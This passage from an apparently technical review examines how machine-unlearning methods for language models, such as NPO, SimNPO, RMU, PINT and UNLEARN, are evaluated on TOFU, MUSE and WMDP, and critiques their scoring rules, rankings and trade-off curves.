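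| | MMLU | Gibberish on forget-set questions | General answer quality | Closest related facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | 0.4 | – | 44.0 |
| GradDiff | 57.2 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| JensUn | 58.9 | 77.2 | 38.1 | 25.3 |
| NPO | 58.2 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| PDU | 58.5 | 79.6 | 47.5 | 30.7 |
| JensUn++ | 57.8 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 38.7 |

MMLU changes by less than one point for every method, but the share of gibberish answers ranges from zero to more than 80%. Testing fluency only on general prompts would not have revealed this, because GradDiff and PDU do almost as well as JensUn++ on those prompts but produce mostly gibberish on the forgotten topics. NPO produces the least gibberish of the four older methods but gives the worst answers to general prompts. On a second model, Ministral-3-3B, NPO again produced far less gibberish than the other older methods (12.8%, against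 58% to 94%), but its general answers were no longer the worst. Evaluations should therefore test fluency on both forget-set and general prompts.

JensUn++ has an advantage in the gibberish column because its training target is a well-formed sentence. IdkNLL and other methods that train towards refusals should share this advantage if the model completes the refusal. Models trained with JensUn often did not, and their answers could begin with part of the refusal, "No idea", and then run on into unrelated text.

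A gibberish detector also misses some bad answers. When Peleg and colleagues asked about a well-known incident in Spears's life, the NPO model gave a short, fluent reply describing an invented scandal. Only a person or a model that checks the content would catch this. Empty answers need a separate rule. PINT, a new method from Shkabrii and colleagues, mostly returned nothing on TOFU at its strongest setting. At a moderate setting, it gave many plausible false answers, as a retrained model does, but it answered a question about one author's usual themes with a string of invented words.

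The opposite mistake is to count a badly formatted answer as evidence of forgetting. To reduce this risk, Fan and colleagues put examples of the desired format in the prompts for their entailment test. The examples made a model that had lost the format but retained the fact more likely to output that fact.

### Closely related knowledge

The last column of the table gives the model's accuracy on facts about the same subject that it should have kept, such as the year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight. The original model scored 44%. GradDiff reduced this to 17.3%, and even JensUn++ reduced it by about five points. MMLU scores don't reflect these losses because the benchmark has almost no questions this close to the forget set.

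Shkabrii and colleagues built a cleaner version of the problem, called bioS. They invented 1,024 people and assigned each person one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Each of the 64 combinations belongs to exactly 16 people, so knowing someone's major does not help a model guess their occupation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on these facts, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 people without affecting their majors. They tested the model with wordings that had not appeared in training. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but RMU also cut accuracy on majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

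The retain set contained the majors of half the people in the test. If RMU had preserved just those majors, it would have scored at least 50%. It scored 19%, so it got at most 38% of them right. The loss therefore extended to facts in the retain set.

RMU's forget loss suggests why. For forget-set activations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with mean $\bar z$, it splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2 = \lVert \bar z - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert_2^2$$

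One part moves the average activation to the random target $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The other shrinks the differences between activations and reaches zero only when they are all identical. When they are identical, later layers cannot distinguish one person or question from another. PINT instead reduces the statistical dependence between the final layer's activations and the tokens that follow them, so the activations can still differ. This would explain how it removes "manager" and keeps "physics" for the same person.

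Shkabrii and colleagues tuned RMU over several layers and settings, and the gap remained, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain it. However, they compared their own method, PINT, only with RMU, on a 1-billion-parameter model and a task that suits PINT's design. The WMDP paper introduced RMU to remove whole fields of knowledge, which doesn't require separating two facts about one person. The result is a good reason not to use RMU to remove a single attribute of a person, but it doesn't show how NPO or IdkDPO would do on the same task.

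Some of this damage comes from the retain set rather than the method. Peleg and colleagues first trained on a narrower set of Challenger questions, in the style of an earlier benchmark, with no retained facts about the shuttle. RMU lowered accuracy on general knowledge only from 86% to 84%, but it lowered accuracy on the most closely related facts from 44% to zero. The team then added retain questions about the shuttle, questions that shared the forget set's wording, and unrelated questions that contained the same terms. Average accuracy on all retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2% for GradDiff and from 39.5% to 46.8% for PDU, compared with 51.1% for the original model. NPO fell from 40.8% to 39.8%, contrary to the team's claim that retention improved for every method except RMU.

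So a test for this kind of damage should include questions about the same people, places or events as the forget set, at graded distances from the facts in that set. The test facts must not appear in the retain set, or a method could pass by training the model on them.

### Prompts that mention the forgotten material

In most benchmarks, each question concerns either the forget set or the retain set, never both. Thaker and colleagues argue that this rewards methods for telling the two kinds of question apart. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used tests with this structure. They also "solved" TOFU with a keyword filter that leaves the model's weights, and the information stored in them, unchanged. The filter searches each question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. It refused every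 forget-set question on the two smaller tasks and 99.7% on the largest, and it changed no retain-set answers.

A less deliberate case involved ECO, a method that trains a classifier to spot forget-set prompts and corrupts them before they reach the model. On WMDP, the evaluation software opens each prompt with a line that names the topic. The classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which often appears in MMLU topics but not in WMDP topics. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the opening line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance. This finding applies to the first version of the ECO paper.

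Thaker and colleagues then tested prompts that involve both forgotten and retained information. They assumed no attacker, only a user asking ordinary questions in English. On TOFU, they joined a question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. In their example, a retrained model invents an answer about the forgotten Nikolai Abilov and correctly names the retained Adwoa Ampomah. A model trained to refuse declined the whole prompt. ECO usually did the same, but in this example it answered both questions correctly and so revealed the forgotten name. For both methods, answers about retained authors got much worse when the questions were paired. GradAscent's answers scored about the same either way, although they were worse to begin with. On the standard test, it would look like the weakest of the three, and the test would not show that pairing questions barely changes its score.

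One experiment replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in WMDP's forget corpus. It excluded questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. Because the correct option stayed in place, a sound model should do at least as well as before. The original Zephyr-7B generally improved, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. RMU's overall accuracy dropped by 28% (evidently percentage points, since it ended near chance). RMU+LAT, the variant with extra training against recovery, fell below chance in every category tested.

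Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that language models are sensitive to wording in general, which might explain the weakness without unlearning. On the MMLU test, however, the original model improved, which shows that unlearning introduced the weakness there. The evidence covers only one inserted term and two related methods, so it is a narrow basis for judging other families of methods.

Peleg and colleagues found a similar reaction in models that had unlearned the Challenger disaster. They asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L". After training on the narrower question set, RMU's model repeated the word "Answer", and NPO's model answered "C". RMU's model had this reaction to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to "challenger". The forgetting was tied to a string of characters and had little to do with the disaster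 itself.

That also left the facts recoverable through other wordings. On direct questions about the disaster, the model unlearned with RMU revealed only 4% of the facts. When Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, which identify the event by its date or circumstances, the share rose to 80%. On reverse questions, which supply the fact and ask for the event, it was 100%. The scoring was strict, since a single revealing answer to any paraphrase counted against the method. The answers to reverse questions are also easier to guess, because few space shuttles have broken apart in flight. But low rates are possible even under this rule, as JensUn++ revealed nothing on direct and indirect questions and 4% on reverse ones.

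Paired questions and swapped options are easy to add to an existing benchmark, and Thaker and colleagues have published their versions. Harmless questions that contain a forgotten name or term would show whether a model is reacting to single words. Evaluators should also run the original model on each modified test, because otherwise they can't distinguish damage caused by unlearning from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

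### Damage from teaching the material

Fan and colleagues object that teaching a model the TOFU or MUSE data already lowers its general ability. They compared IFEval scores before and after this fine-tuning and found substantial drops on both TOFU and the MUSE news articles. Most utility figures for these benchmarks omit this loss because they use the fine-tuned model as the baseline. For example, if a model scored 0.70 on instruction following at first, 0.40 after learning TOFU's fictitious authors, and 0.38 after unlearning, the method would appear to preserve 95% of the model's ability, although the final score is about 54% of the original.

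A method may also look harmless because fine-tuning had already damaged the capabilities that the utility tests measure. Comparison with the retrained model would not reveal this, since that model has gone through nearly the same fine-tuning. Running the utility tests on the model as it was before any fine-tuning would separate the loss caused by fine-tuning from the loss caused by unlearning.

Fan and colleagues avoided the problem by working mainly on WMDP, which left them without a retrained model for reference. Within either TOFU or MUSE, every method starts from the same weakened fine-tuned model, so the methods' ranking on a general-ability test can still be informative if that model scores well enough for differences to appear.

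## Rankings on fictitious authors and the effect of the scoring rule

No method did well in the earliest TOFU results. Maini and colleagues could make a model forget the larger groups of authors only by ruining the model. The NPO paper proposed a bounded loss to prevent that kind of collapse. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) then criticized NPO's comparison with the original model and introduced SimNPO, which drops it. In NPO, the ratio $r$ starts at 1 for every answer, so the damping of updates has no effect in the early steps. Later, the damping depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting level. NPO may therefore suppress an answer that the original model had barely learned as strongly as one it had memorized. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that SimNPO works well on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

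The inventors of NPO and SimNPO ran those tests themselves. Dorna and colleagues had less at stake when they compared eight methods on TOFU. Two of these researchers had helped develop AltPO, one of the eight methods, but it does not come first in either of their rankings.

### Eight methods and three scores

The team used Llama-3.2-1B and the task that removes 20 authors, or 10% of the data. They ran 27 tuning trials for each method and picked one version to report. That version received three scores, each between 0 and 1.

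The memorization score combines the four metrics that did best in the team's own tests of metrics: extraction strength (ES), exact memorization (EM), the probability of a paraphrased answer (PP) and the truth ratio (TR). Each is subtracted from 1 before the team takes the harmonic mean (HM):

$$m = \text{HM}(1-\text{ES},\; 1-\text{EM},\; 1-\text{PP},\; 1-\text{TR})$$

Despite its name, a higher memorization score means that the model has forgotten more.

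The privacy score $p$ uses four membership-inference attacks. For each, the team measures how closely the unlearned model's result matches the retrained model's, then takes the harmonic mean of the four. For the hold-out texts, the team generated new fictitious authors with the same GPT-4 version and prompts as the original TOFU data.

The utility score $u$ is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and a fluency score for answers about the forgotten authors, both measured relative to the original model.

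The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three category scores. Dorna and colleagues followed the SemEval-2025 unlearning competition in combining them into one score. They also published a second ranking that uses only memorization and utility. The table gives both rankings, ordered by overall score.

| | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
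| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
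| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

One entry, the retrained model's score in the second ranking, differs from the paper. The paper lists 0.58, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47. The 0.58 was probably carried over from the first ranking, since it is close to the three-part mean, which is about 0.57 when computed from the rounded scores.

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper, in which Dorna and colleagues count nine methods in the library. They count 13 in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025. In their conference slides, they still name SimNPO as the best method on TOFU, but warn that the ranking is "highly variable" and depends heavily on how experimenters tune the models.

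### From last place to first

With all three scores, SimNPO leads and GradDiff is last by a wide margin. Without privacy, GradDiff leads and SimNPO drops to sixth. Nobody trained a new model between the two rankings, and the component scores are the same in both. For SimNPO the two calculations are

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.32}+\frac{1}{0.63}+\frac{1}{1.00}} = \frac{3}{5.71} \approx 0.53, \qquad \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.32}+\frac{1}{1.00}} = \frac{2}{4.13} \approx 0.48$$

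and for GradDiff they are

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.003}+\frac{1}{0.79}} \approx \frac{3}{336} \approx 0.009, \qquad \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.79}} = \frac{2}{2.30} \approx 0.87$$

The paper's 0.49 for SimNPO presumably comes from unrounded scores. SimNPO's own score hardly changes. It falls in the ranking because five other methods no longer lose points for weak privacy. Four of the five have privacy scores of 0.5 or less and were in the middle or lower half of the first ranking.

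GradDiff's privacy score contributes 333 of the 336 in its first denominator. A harmonic mean of three numbers can't exceed three times the smallest, so a privacy score of 0.003 limits GradDiff's overall score to 0.009, whatever its other two scores are. The limit for NPO, AltPO and IdkDPO is 0.18. Raising NPO's memorization score from 0.52 to a perfect 1 would raise its overall score from 0.15 to 0.16, while raising its privacy score from 0.06 to just the original model's level of 0.10 would raise it to 0.23.

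This also makes the middle of the first ranking hard to interpret. AltPO, IdkNLL, NPO and IdkDPO all score 0.14 or 0.15, and rounding in the privacy column alone could reorder them. Unlike the other three, IdkNLL has forgotten very little, with a memorization score of 0.08. SimNPO's lead over RMU is also uncertain, because the two would tie if SimNPO's privacy score were 0.61 instead of 0.63, and the comparison has only one version of each method. The two models would still suit different users, because SimNPO keeps all of its utility and RMU loses 39%.

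The two-part ranking has a more basic problem. It puts the retrained model, which is TOFU's definition of success, below six of the eight methods. The reason is that a higher memorization score always counts as better:

$$S = \frac{2mu}{m+u}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial m} = \frac{2u^2}{(m+u)^2} > 0$$

The retrained model's memorization score is only 0.31, because it can still predict much of the phrasing. Forgetting more than the retrained model does still raises a method's score under the two-part rule. A model that forgot as much as GradDiff (0.97) could lose about 69% of its utility and still tie with the retrained model.

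Dorna and colleagues likewise say that GradDiff ranks first because it over-forgets easily and this ranking does not penalize over-forgetting. They conclude that a developer who cares about privacy should detect when the model has returned to its "default" behaviour and stop unlearning at that point.

### Whether privacy should count

The obvious reason to include the privacy score is that it returns the retrained model to first place, at 0.58. Without it, the rule ranks that model seventh, even though it is TOFU's own target for unlearning, so the rule must be measuring something other than closeness to that target. Dorna and colleagues similarly criticize Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison for measuring both forgetting and retention with extraction strength alone, which cannot detect over-forgetting.

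The privacy score also adds information to the memorization score. SimNPO's memorization score is almost identical to the retrained model's (0.32 against 0.31), but its privacy score is 0.63, not 1. RMU and NPO forget similar amounts, with memorization scores of 0.47 and 0.52, but RMU scores 0.50 on privacy and NPO scores 0.06. The original model, before any unlearning, scores 0.10, so NPO's model is less like the retrained model than the original was, as measured by these attacks.

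However, Dorna and colleagues found membership inference fragile in their own tests of metrics, and they advise against relying on it alone. Their ranking formally follows this advice, since membership inference affects only the privacy score, which is one of three. In practice, privacy decides most of the order, because the scores are combined with a harmonic mean and the very small ones are privacy scores.

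Most developers could not compute a privacy score, so the team chose which version of each method to report by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility. This was fair, but the final score also included privacy. GradDiff's 0.003 therefore belongs to a version picked partly for how much it forgot. A gentler version might have scored much better on privacy, so the first ranking probably places methods that can be stopped earlier too low.

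Some of these difficulties come from the harmonic mean or from membership inference, and a different rule could avoid them while keeping the retrained model as the target. The next table applies three such rules to the published scores:

- The first takes an ordinary average of memorization, privacy and utility.
- The second ignores privacy and replaces the memorization score with its closeness to the retrained model's, $\min(m/0.31,\; 0.31/m)$, so forgetting too much costs as much as forgetting too little. It then takes the harmonic mean with utility.
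- The third does the same with $\min(m/0.31,\; 1)$, which gives no credit for forgetting beyond the retrained model but no penalty either.

| | Ordinary average of three | Closeness and utility | Capped forgetting and utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| AltPO | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| IdkDPO | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
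| UNDIAL | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

SimNPO comes first under all three rules, as it did in the team's main ranking. It does not come first under the plain two-part rule, which rewards forgetting beyond the retrained model and has no penalty to offset that reward. The two rules that include privacy also use the uncapped memorization score, but their privacy score falls as a model moves away from the retrained one. SimNPO's lead therefore depends on accepting the retrained model as the target, but not on membership inference. IdkNLL comes last under every rule except the three-part harmonic mean, where it ties with NPO and AltPO.

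The other positions are much less stable. GradDiff goes from last to second when an ordinary average replaces the harmonic mean of the same three scores. RMU is second in the main ranking but falls to sixth or seventh when privacy is left out and excess forgetting earns no credit, because nothing then offsets its loss of utility. NPO almost ties with SimNPO under the capped rule.

The right rule depends on the reason for unlearning. If a person has asked for their data to be deleted, over-forgetting can itself reveal the deletion, so the score should penalize it. The closeness rule does this more gently than the privacy score. However, it misses the difference between RMU and NPO that the attacks detect, so it can supplement the privacy score but not fully replace it. If the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, over-forgetting matters only if it does damage elsewhere, so the capped rule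 fits better. The plain two-part rule has no obvious purpose, since it rewards a method for continuing to damage answers about the forgotten authors after the facts are gone.

Dorna and colleagues leave open which ranking method is ideal. They have released the models, so other researchers can rescore them. Until researchers agree on a method, a table with the separate scores and a row for the retrained model is more useful than any single total.

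### UNLEARN and the p-value threshold

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a more recent comparison, uses a pass mark instead of the combined score. It counts unlearning as successful when forget quality, TOFU's p-value, exceeds 0.1. Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into several languages and tested seven methods, again with 10% of the authors to forget. They developed one of the seven, UNLEARN, and have applied for a patent on it.

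UNLEARN changes the weights directly. It first trains a small matrix $T$ for each layer, one layer at a time, to capture what that layer contributes to the forget-set task. It then removes from $T$ the directions that related tasks also use, which leaves $T'$, and subtracts a mixture of the two from the layer's weights $W$:

$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T$$

An $\alpha$ close to 1 protects the related tasks, and a smaller one forgets more aggressively.

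The table gives the English results for six of the methods. Each percentage is the share of the original model's utility that remains, and the second figure is the p-value. FLAT trains only on the forget set, by maximizing a statistical divergence.

| | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNLEARN | 97%, 0.257 | 93%, 0.334 | 92%, 0.315 |
| FLAT | 98%, 0.084 | 99%, 0.069 | 96%, 0.077 |
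| NPO | 37%, 0.029 | 32%, 0.059 | 22%, 0.047 |
| GradDiff | 94%, below 10⁻¹³ | 93%, below 10⁻¹³ | 90%, below 10⁻¹³ |
| Preference optimization | 86%, below 10⁻¹³ | 86%, below 10⁻¹³ | 76%, below 10⁻¹³ |
| GradAscent | 0%, below 10⁻¹³ | 0%, below 10⁻¹³ | 0%, below 10⁻¹³ |

The seventh method, which adds a drift penalty, also lost all its utility. UNLEARN is thus the only method to pass on these three models, and its utility stays close to the original's. Lizzo and Heck (2026) repeat this result in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* as their reason for studying UNLEARN further.

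The p-value in Lizzo and Heck must compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, as in the TOFU paper, although they describe it as a comparison with the original model. Their original Llama 3 model has a p-value of about $2\times10^{-21}$, whereas a model compared with itself would score 1. The test therefore penalizes over-forgetting as well as under-forgetting, which makes it closer to the three-part ranking than to the two-part one.

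UNLEARN's lead over FLAT in English depends heavily on the threshold. At the more common threshold of 0.05, FLAT would pass on all three models, and it keeps more utility than UNLEARN on each. The p-values can be converted back into $D$, the gap between the two models' truth-ratio curves. With 400 questions, the large-sample formula gives gaps on Llama 3 of about 0.07 for UNLEARN, 0.09 for FLAT, 0.10 for NPO and 0.38 for GradDiff. Only UNLEARN passes at the threshold actually used, although FLAT and NPO have similar gaps.

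The results also vary by more than the gap between FLAT's p-value and the threshold. For UNLEARN on Mixtral in English, the first paper reports a p-value of 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another, and the utility scores also differ. On Llama 2, an older model, FLAT and NPO pass as well, with p-values of 0.113 and 0.153, though UNLEARN still does better on both forgetting and utility.

NPO kept 99% of the original model's utility in the tests by Dorna and colleagues, but between 22% and 37% here. The gap is hard to explain because the models differ and the training may too. The version in the shared library also trains on the retain set and had 27 tuning trials, and an NPO run without either would probably do more damage. None of the methods that did best in the three-part ranking (SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL) is among the seven, so we cannot tell from these results whether UNLEARN would beat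 them.

UNLEARN has a clearer advantage over FLAT when the questions are in another language. After unlearning in English, Lizzo and Heck asked about the same facts in Spanish. UNLEARN passed on all three models, while FLAT's p-values fell below $10^{-11}$. On Llama 3, FLAT's Spanish result was about as bad as the original model's. FLAT evidently came close to passing only in the language of training, and a small change of threshold would not make it pass in Spanish.

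UNLEARN has a similar but milder weakness. On Llama 3, the model that had unlearned in English passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script, with a p-value of 0.04. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of the sampled questions in the original script and 94.25% of the romanized ones. After unlearning in Hindi, the model passed only in the original script. Lizzo and Heck conclude that success in one language is not enough to show that the information has become inaccessible. However, a failed test does not prove that the information is still accessible, because the test only detects a difference from the retrained model, not whether the unlearned model would state the facts.

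## Comparing whole trade-off curves

Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each method on TOFU and reported one, so each row of their table is one point on that method's trade-off curve. Nearly every method has a setting that trades utility for forgetting. A higher learning rate or a lower weight on the retain loss usually makes the model forget more but also lose more utility. Two methods may therefore get different results only because one was run with more aggressive settings.

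Some pairs of versions can be ranked without a scoring rule. Let $f$ be a version's forgetting score and $u$ its utility, with higher values better for both. Version $a$ dominates version $b$ if

$$f_a \ge f_b \quad\text{and}\quad u_a \ge u_b,$$

with at least one of the two strictly greater. The Pareto frontier consists of the versions that no other version dominates. On the memorization and utility scores in the TOFU table, NPO (0.52 and 0.99) dominates RMU (0.47 and 0.61). UNDIAL, IdkNLL and, going by the rounded scores, IdkDPO also drop out. The other four form a frontier that runs from GradDiff, which forgets most, through AltPO and NPO to SimNPO, which keeps the most utility. Their order depends entirely on how much weight each score gets.

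Dominance between two versions doesn't settle which method is better, because another RMU setting might have kept more utility. Comparing methods requires a frontier for each one, built from all its trained versions $i$:

$$U(t) = \max\{u_i : f_i \ge t\}$$

A method's trade-off curve shows, for each forgetting level $t$, the best utility the method reaches while forgetting at least that much. One method dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher for at least one $t$.

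### Curves that cross

Fan and colleagues drew trade-off curves on WMDP for RMU, SimNPO and IdkDPO, the top-ranked methods in their three families. They varied the weight on the retain loss for RMU and SimNPO, and the preference setting $\beta$ for IdkDPO, then fitted a curve to each method's results. While utility stays reasonably high, RMU leaves less hazardous knowledge in the model than SimNPO. SimNPO gets closer to removing all of it, but reduces utility more.

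Neither method dominates the other, so a developer has to set a utility floor $u_{\min}$ and compare the most forgetting that each method achieves above it:

$$F(u_{\min}) = \max\{f_i : u_i \ge u_{\min}\}$$

RMU ranks higher when the floor is high, but SimNPO overtakes it once the floor is low enough. Evaluators should fix the floor before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that makes their preferred method win.

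SimNPO's advantage at the low end of the utility scale may come partly from how forgetting is scored. The forgetting score here is the harmonic mean of multiple-choice accuracy and the entailment score for written answers, where lower is better. In the main results, RMU has an accuracy of 0.27 and an entailment score of 0.16, which gives about 0.20. SimNPO's entailment score rounds to 0.00, so its mean would be almost zero even with perfect multiple-choice accuracy. Subtracting each part from 1 before taking the mean, as Dorna and colleagues did, would prevent a very low score on one part from hiding a high score on the other.

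Each curve also comes from varying only one setting, so it does not show the full frontier. Varying the learning rate as well might raise any of the curves.

### The area under the frontier

Shkabrii and colleagues compared frontiers on a larger scale when they introduced PINT. They tested it against GradAscent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU, but no refusal-based method. The eight settings were the three TOFU tasks, the two MUSE corpora, WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, and a test called Gaussian poisons. For the poisons, Sebastian Bordt and PINT co-author Martin Pawelczyk had added random noise to some of a model's pre-training sequences. Unlearning succeeds if a statistical test can no longer detect a trace of that noise, so judging success doesn't require a retrained model.

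The search covered about 2,400 configurations and took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. Within each benchmark, every method used the same starting model, data, optimizer, batch size and training length. On most benchmarks, the team started from published settings and widened the ranges until the runs went from almost no change to the target level of forgetting.

To reduce each frontier to one number, they first put the scores on a common scale. If $s_0$ is the original model's score on the forgetting metric, $s^*$ is the target and $s_i$ is the score of version $i$, then

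$$f_i = \min\left(\frac{s_0 - s_i}{s_0 - s^*},\,1\right), \qquad u_i = \min\left(\frac{U_i}{U_0},\,1\right), \qquad A = \int_0^1 U(t)\,dt$$

where $U_i$ is the version's raw utility and $U_0$ the original model's. On WMDP, utility means MMLU accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The area $A$ is 1 if the method reaches the target without losing utility, and 0 if it doesn't forget at all.

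PINT's average area was 0.95, and no baseline exceeded 0.90. Averaged over all levels of forgetting, PINT therefore fell 5% short of full utility, and the baselines fell at least 10% short. A method scores zero at any level of forgetting it doesn't reach, so the shortfall can reflect weak forgetting as well as lost utility.

The cap on utility matters most on TOFU, where training on some of the test answers lifts NPO and UNDIAL above the original model. Suppose a method has a relative utility of 1.10 up to half the target level of forgetting and 0.80 beyond it. Its area is 0.95 without the cap, the same as for a method that stays at 0.95 throughout, but 0.90 with the cap. The cap doesn't remove the whole advantage, because a gain that stays below it, such as a rise from 0.90 to 0.98, still counts in full.

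Because forgetting is capped, over-forgetting neither raises nor lowers a method's score. When forgetting is measured by word overlap, even the empty answers from PINT's strongest setting on TOFU count as complete forgetting.

### What an average area can hide

An area gives equal weight to every level of forgetting, including levels that no developer would accept. Consider two invented methods. Method X has three versions and method Y has one:

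| | Forgetting | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, gentle | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| X, medium | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| X, harsh | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0.88 |

Their areas are

$$A_X = 0.5(0.98) + 0.3(0.95) + 0.2(0.60) = 0.895, \qquad A_Y = 0.88$$

X has the larger area under its curve, but Y is the better choice for anyone who needs the target level of forgetting, because it keeps 88% of the original utility at that level while X keeps 60%. Averaging utility only over forgetting levels above 0.8 would give 0.60 for X and 0.88 for Y. A comparison that reports areas should therefore also report utility at the target.

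Averaging over benchmarks raises a similar problem. Shkabrii and colleagues count the three TOFU tasks as one value, so the average covers six values, and a lead of 0.05 means a total lead of 0.30 across them. PINT had its largest advantage on the poisons, where it made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 63% for the best baseline. This test may account for much of the average lead. The paper's summary chart also rescales the areas on each benchmark so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes small differences look as large as big ones.

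The height of a frontier also depends on how widely someone has searched. Another run can raise $U(t)$ but never lower it, and some of the gain will be luck. If every version of a method had a true utility of 0.90 and its measured score varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 10 independent runs would score about 0.915 on average and the best of 100 about 0.925. Shkabrii and colleagues used the same random seed for every method and built the frontiers from the test scores they report, so the areas probably include some of this luck.

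The methods also differed in how much they were tuned. GradAscent has only a learning rate to tune, PINT has one more setting, and SimNPO had up to four more in these tests. PINT's lead therefore can't come from having more settings, although the number of values tried for each also matters. Tuning budgets were most even for the poisons, with nine runs per method.

Even a full trade-off curve depends on how forgetting is measured. When Shkabrii and colleagues tested unlearning on the MUSE news articles, no method matched the retrained model's score on questions about the forget set without losing at least a third of its utility. On word-for-word reproduction in the same runs, PINT reached the retrained model's level while keeping 91% of its utility, GradAscent 83% and RMU 68%.

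### Matching utility by mixing models

Wang and colleagues compare methods at one level of retention instead of along a whole curve. They mix the weights of the original model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The comparison uses the largest $\alpha$ for each method that preserves a fixed share of the original model's extraction strength on retained data (90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5). This gives every method roughly the same retention, and the methods are then ranked by extraction strength on the forget set, with the lowest first.

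Tuning each method to the same retention is difficult. Wang and colleagues found that small changes in settings could alter the results sharply and that even intensive tuning often missed the desired level. Each attempt also requires another training run, while mixing requires only more evaluation, and its scores change fairly smoothly with $\alpha$.

Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on both retained and forget-set data. Method P lowers these scores to 0.20 and 0.00, and method Q lowers them to 0.60 and 0.20. P forgets more and Q retains more, so neither dominates. A 90% floor requires a retained score of 0.72. If scores change in a straight line with $\alpha$, the mixtures are:

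- P: $0.80 - 0.60\alpha = 0.72$, so $\alpha \approx 0.13$ and the forget-set score is $0.80 - 0.80(0.13) \approx 0.69$.
- Q: $0.80 - 0.20\alpha = 0.72$, so $\alpha = 0.40$ and the forget-set score is $0.80 - 0.60(0.40) = 0.56$.

Q ranks higher because it loses less retained knowledge for each unit of forgetting.

Real models can deviate far from a straight line. The next table gives extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B on the TOFU task that removes 10 authors. The original model scores 0.83 on retained data and 0.77 on the forget set.

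| | Retained, before mixing | Forget set, before mixing | Retained, after mixing | Forget set, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAscent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GradAscent with drift penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, GradAscent and RMU look identical because both models are ruined. After mixing, the RMU model reveals much less of the forgotten material than the GradAscent model does. NPO recovers most of its lost retention and keeps almost all of its forgetting. At this level of retention, a straight line between the scores of the original and unlearned NPO models would give about 0.55 on the forget set, but Wang and colleagues measured 0.11. For GradAscent, the straight line gives 0.73, close to the measured 0.70. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the models between the two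 endpoints, none of which the unlearning method produced.

This matters less if the developer also plans to mix the unlearned model with the original before release, as Wang and colleagues suggest, even for plain GradAscent. But the comparison then measures each method combined with mixing, so it may be misleading for a method used alone. Mixing also restores part of the original weights, so the removed knowledge may be easier to recover from the mixture than from the unlearned model.

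The matching was also looser than the 90% rule implies. The floor on this task is 0.745, but four of the six methods in the full comparison ended below it, including the two with the lowest forget-set scores. GradAscent ended above it and could have moved further towards its unlearned version. These mismatches may arise because the published search procedure returns the last $\alpha$ it tried, even if that value failed the test. Wang and colleagues report that changing the required share didn't change how the methods ranked on this task, at least for the original wording of the answers.

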